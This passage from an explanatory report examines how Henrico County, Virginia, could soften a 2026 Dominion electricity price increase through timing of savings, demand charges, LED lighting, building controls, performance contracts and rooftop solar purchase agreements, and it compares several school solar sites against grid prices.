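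A 2% saving would be hard to detect in the county's electric bills. A hot summer or a cold January could easily change use by more than that, and Henrico was opening new and rebuilt schools in the same year. A fair test would compare kilowatt-hours, not dollars, in the same buildings before and after the email, and adjust for the weather. Sending reminders to only some buildings and comparing them with the rest would be better, because both groups would have the same weather.

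### Why timing matters

The figures in the table are based on the average price per kilowatt-hour. They overstate the savings for many of the county's buildings, because part of that average comes from demand charges.

Suppose a school uses 100,000 kilowatt-hours in a month and reaches a peak of 400 kilowatts. It pays 8.75 cents per kilowatt-hour and a demand charge of $12.50 per kilowatt. (These prices are invented, but they produce the same 13.75-cent average.)

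| | Monthly bill | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Before any savings | $13,750 | |
| 5% fewer kilowatt-hours, all at night | $13,312 | $438 (3.2%) |
| 5% fewer kilowatt-hours and a 5% lower peak | $13,062 | $688 (5%) |
| The same, with a contract minimum of 400 kilowatts | $13,312 | $438 (3.2%) |

Turning off computers and lights after work resembles the second row. If the invented prices applied to all the county's buildings, those two changes would save about $169,000 instead of $265,000, and the total for all five requests would fall to around $430,000.

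In the last row, Dominion bills the school for its contract minimum of 400 kilowatts, so the school gets no credit for lowering its peak by 20 kilowatts. A facilities manager would want to know each building's minimum before spending money to lower its peak.

A short burst of electricity use can be expensive. Dominion's Schedule 10, a rate the SCC sets for large businesses, measures demand over 30-minute intervals, according to OpenEI (2025), a public database of utility rates. Henrico does not pay that rate, but Burr and Lord told VEPGA's members that one of their schedules, Schedule 132, will change to resemble it in July 2028. At the school in the example, running a single heater during the half hour of highest use adds almost $19 to that month's demand charge but only 7 cents to the charge for electricity.

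Electricity saved at the right moment can therefore be worth more than the average price. Lowering the blinds on a hot afternoon reduces demand when the air conditioning is working hardest. In a building with electric heating, turning off space heaters on a cold morning has the same effect.

The 2026 increase made night savings more valuable. Most of the increase was for fuel, which customers pay for by the kilowatt-hour. If Henrico's accounts match the VEPGA average, its fuel charge rose from about 1.9 to 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The county avoids that charge on every kilowatt-hour it saves, at any hour.

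### Lighting, controls and efficiency contracts

Some measures save electricity without anyone having to remember to do anything. LED lights, for example, can use about half as much electricity as the fluorescent tubes they replace. In a classroom with 800 watts of fluorescent lighting on for 2,000 hours a year, that would save 800 kilowatt-hours, or $110. If the new lights cost $1,000 to buy and install, the savings would cover the cost in about nine years. At the old price of 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would have taken more than eleven years.

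Heating and cooling offer larger savings because they usually account for a big part of a building's electricity. If they make up 40% of the county's use, automatic controls that cut that use by 10% would lower the whole bill by 4%, or $1 million a year, about twice as much as the five habits would save. Controls can also start the equipment in stages on a Monday morning so that it doesn't all reach full power within the same half hour.

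A county that lacks the money for such work can sign an energy performance contract. A contractor installs the equipment and guarantees a certain level of savings, which the county uses to pay for the work. Suppose Henrico borrowed $10 million at 4% for a project that reduced its bill by 6%. Repaying the loan over 15 years would cost about $900,000 a year. The project would have saved $1.2 million a year at the old rates, leaving $300,000 after the loan payment. At the new rates, which are 25% higher, it would save $1.5 million and leave $600,000, twice as much.

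The county has already done some of this. Its first two buildings with solar panels, Libbie Mill Library and a mental health center, were green buildings, according to Henrico County's *Savings and Sustainability with Solar Renewable Energy* (2020). The county has built to the LEED standard for 15 years, so the cheapest remaining savings are probably in older buildings. The Public Safety Building, for example, dates from 1981, and the county has renovated it at least twice.

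Burr and Lord wrote that under the new VEPGA contract, Dominion will replace older mercury vapor and metal halide streetlights with LEDs over four years starting in July 2026, and that customers can choose the fixture they prefer. Dominion also agreed to meet with VEPGA members by September 1, 2026 to gauge their interest in a "virtual power plant" pilot. Such a program pays many customers to reduce demand at the same time, so the utility needs less generation at the peak. A school district with automatic controls would be well placed to take part.

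Dominion also runs efficiency programs for its customers. The programs' reported savings grew from 839,243 megawatt-hours in 2022 to 1,275,955 in 2025, about seven times what Henrico's government and schools use in a year. Dominion still missed its state targets, according to *The 2026 Report of the Independent Monitor* (Virginia Energy Efficiency Stakeholder Process, 2026). The SCC approves these programs for the utility, so a county that buys power under a separate contract may not qualify.

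(The monitor's summary overstates the progress in one place. It describes the combined annual savings of Dominion and Appalachian Power as having more than doubled since 2022, but its own figures show an increase of 64%.)

### Rooftop solar

Henrico gets most of its solar power through power purchase agreements. A company installs, owns and maintains panels on a county roof, and the county buys the electricity at a price set in advance. Henrico County's *Solar Power Purchase Agreement Services* (2025) allows agreements of up to 25 years for rooftop panels and up to 30 years for panels on the ground.

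The first two solar systems started up in 2019 and would have cost the county more than $1 million to buy. The county has completed or planned 18 solar projects since the program began, according to Henrico County's *Henrico's Bright Future in Solar Energy*. In January 2023, the supervisors approved one of them, a 349-kilowatt system on a closed landfill. The county leases the site to a Dominion subsidiary for $1 a year and planned to use the electricity to run a nearby sewage pump station, according to Henrico County's *Agreement with BrightSuite would provide renewable electricity for pump station* (2023).

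The supplier in the 2025 contract, another Dominion subsidiary, listed 4 megawatts of panels at ten Henrico sites, nine of them operating. If those panels produce as much per kilowatt as the supplier predicts for its new rooftop systems, all ten sites would generate about 5.3 million kilowatt-hours a year, or about 3% of what the county buys from the grid. With a fixed or slowly rising solar price, the county would avoid the 25% increase on this electricity, which would otherwise add about $146,000 to its yearly cost.

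The 2025 contract covers possible systems at four school buildings and a parking deck. The table compares their first-year costs with grid electricity, using the larger of the supplier's two designs for each elementary school. The contract prices would rise 1% a year.

| Site | First-year output (kilowatt-hours) | Solar price | Result at 11-cent grid price | Result at 13.75 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
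| Hermitage High School career center | 372,045 | 10.4 cents | Saves $2,200 | Saves $12,500 |
| Jackson Davis Elementary | 582,208 | 11.2 cents | Loses $1,200 | Saves $14,800 |
| R.C. Longan Elementary | 561,718 | 10.9 cents | Saves $600 | Saves $16,000 |
| Virginia Randolph Academy | 411,768 | 11.7 cents | Loses $2,900 | Saves $8,400 |
| Government center parking deck | 1,250,064 | 16.8 cents | Loses $72,500 | Loses $38,100 |

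The four school solar systems together would have roughly broken even in their first year at the old grid price. At the new price, they would save about $52,000, or 1% of the county's extra cost. Recovering $5 million at that rate of saving per kilowatt-hour would take more solar power than all the electricity Henrico uses.

The savings should grow, because the charts in Henrico County's contract are based on the assumption that grid prices will rise by 3% a year. At that rate, the career center would save about $365,000 over 25 years if the starting price is 11 cents, or about $710,000 if it is 13.75 cents.

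Solar panels on the parking deck cost more because they need a steel canopy to hold them. The contract's charts show the project losing about $883,000 over 25 years. With the higher starting price, it would gain about $280,000 over that period, but it would lose money in each of the first 11 years. That would be a poor investment for a county trying to reduce its bills now. The gain depends on the 2026 increase being permanent, but part of the increase repays a past fuel shortfall and should eventually end.

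Demand charges weaken the financial case for solar, as they do for turning off lights. The charts value the panels' output at the full average price of grid electricity. But if a cloud passes over a school during the half hour when it uses the most electricity, the panels may do little to reduce the peak that sets its demand charge. At the hypothetical price of 8.75 cents per kilowatt-hour plus a demand charge, every system in the table could lose money at first.

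Several other terms affect the price:

- **Certificates.** Henrico would keep the renewable energy certificates, which entitle their owner to claim credit for the solar power. Giving them to the supplier would lower the price by 1.9 cents per kilowatt-hour and save about $37,000 a year at the four schools. The county would then lose its claim to be using renewable energy.
- **Grid connection.** Systems below 250 kilowatts of usable output do not have to pay for upgrades to Dominion's lines. For a larger system, every $10,000 of upgrades beyond the first $16,000 would raise the price by 0.22 cents. This is why the supplier offered a smaller design for each elementary school.
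- **Tax credit.** The prices assume that the federal investment tax credit remains available to the supplier.
- **Standby charges.** Dominion can charge some customers for keeping power ready in case their own panels stop producing. Burr and Lord wrote that one such charge will not apply to systems whose connection Dominion had approved by July 1, 2026. Later projects may not get that exemption.

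Solar power has also become more expensive, so a county that signed before the grid price jumped got a better deal than one that waited. The Fairfax agreements fixed the rooftop price at 6.9 cents, The Washington Times reported in 2019. In 2025, Henrico's supplier offered fixed prices of 11.3 to 12.8 cents for the schools.

### The county's share of regional demand

Henrico's offices and schools use 182 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 21 megawatts. Cutting that by 20% would free up about 4 megawatts, and the five habits in the cooperative scenario would free up less than half a megawatt. Dominion expects its data center demand to grow by 540 to 700 megawatts a year. At that rate, it would take about two weeks for new demand to use up the power saved by closing every county office and school.
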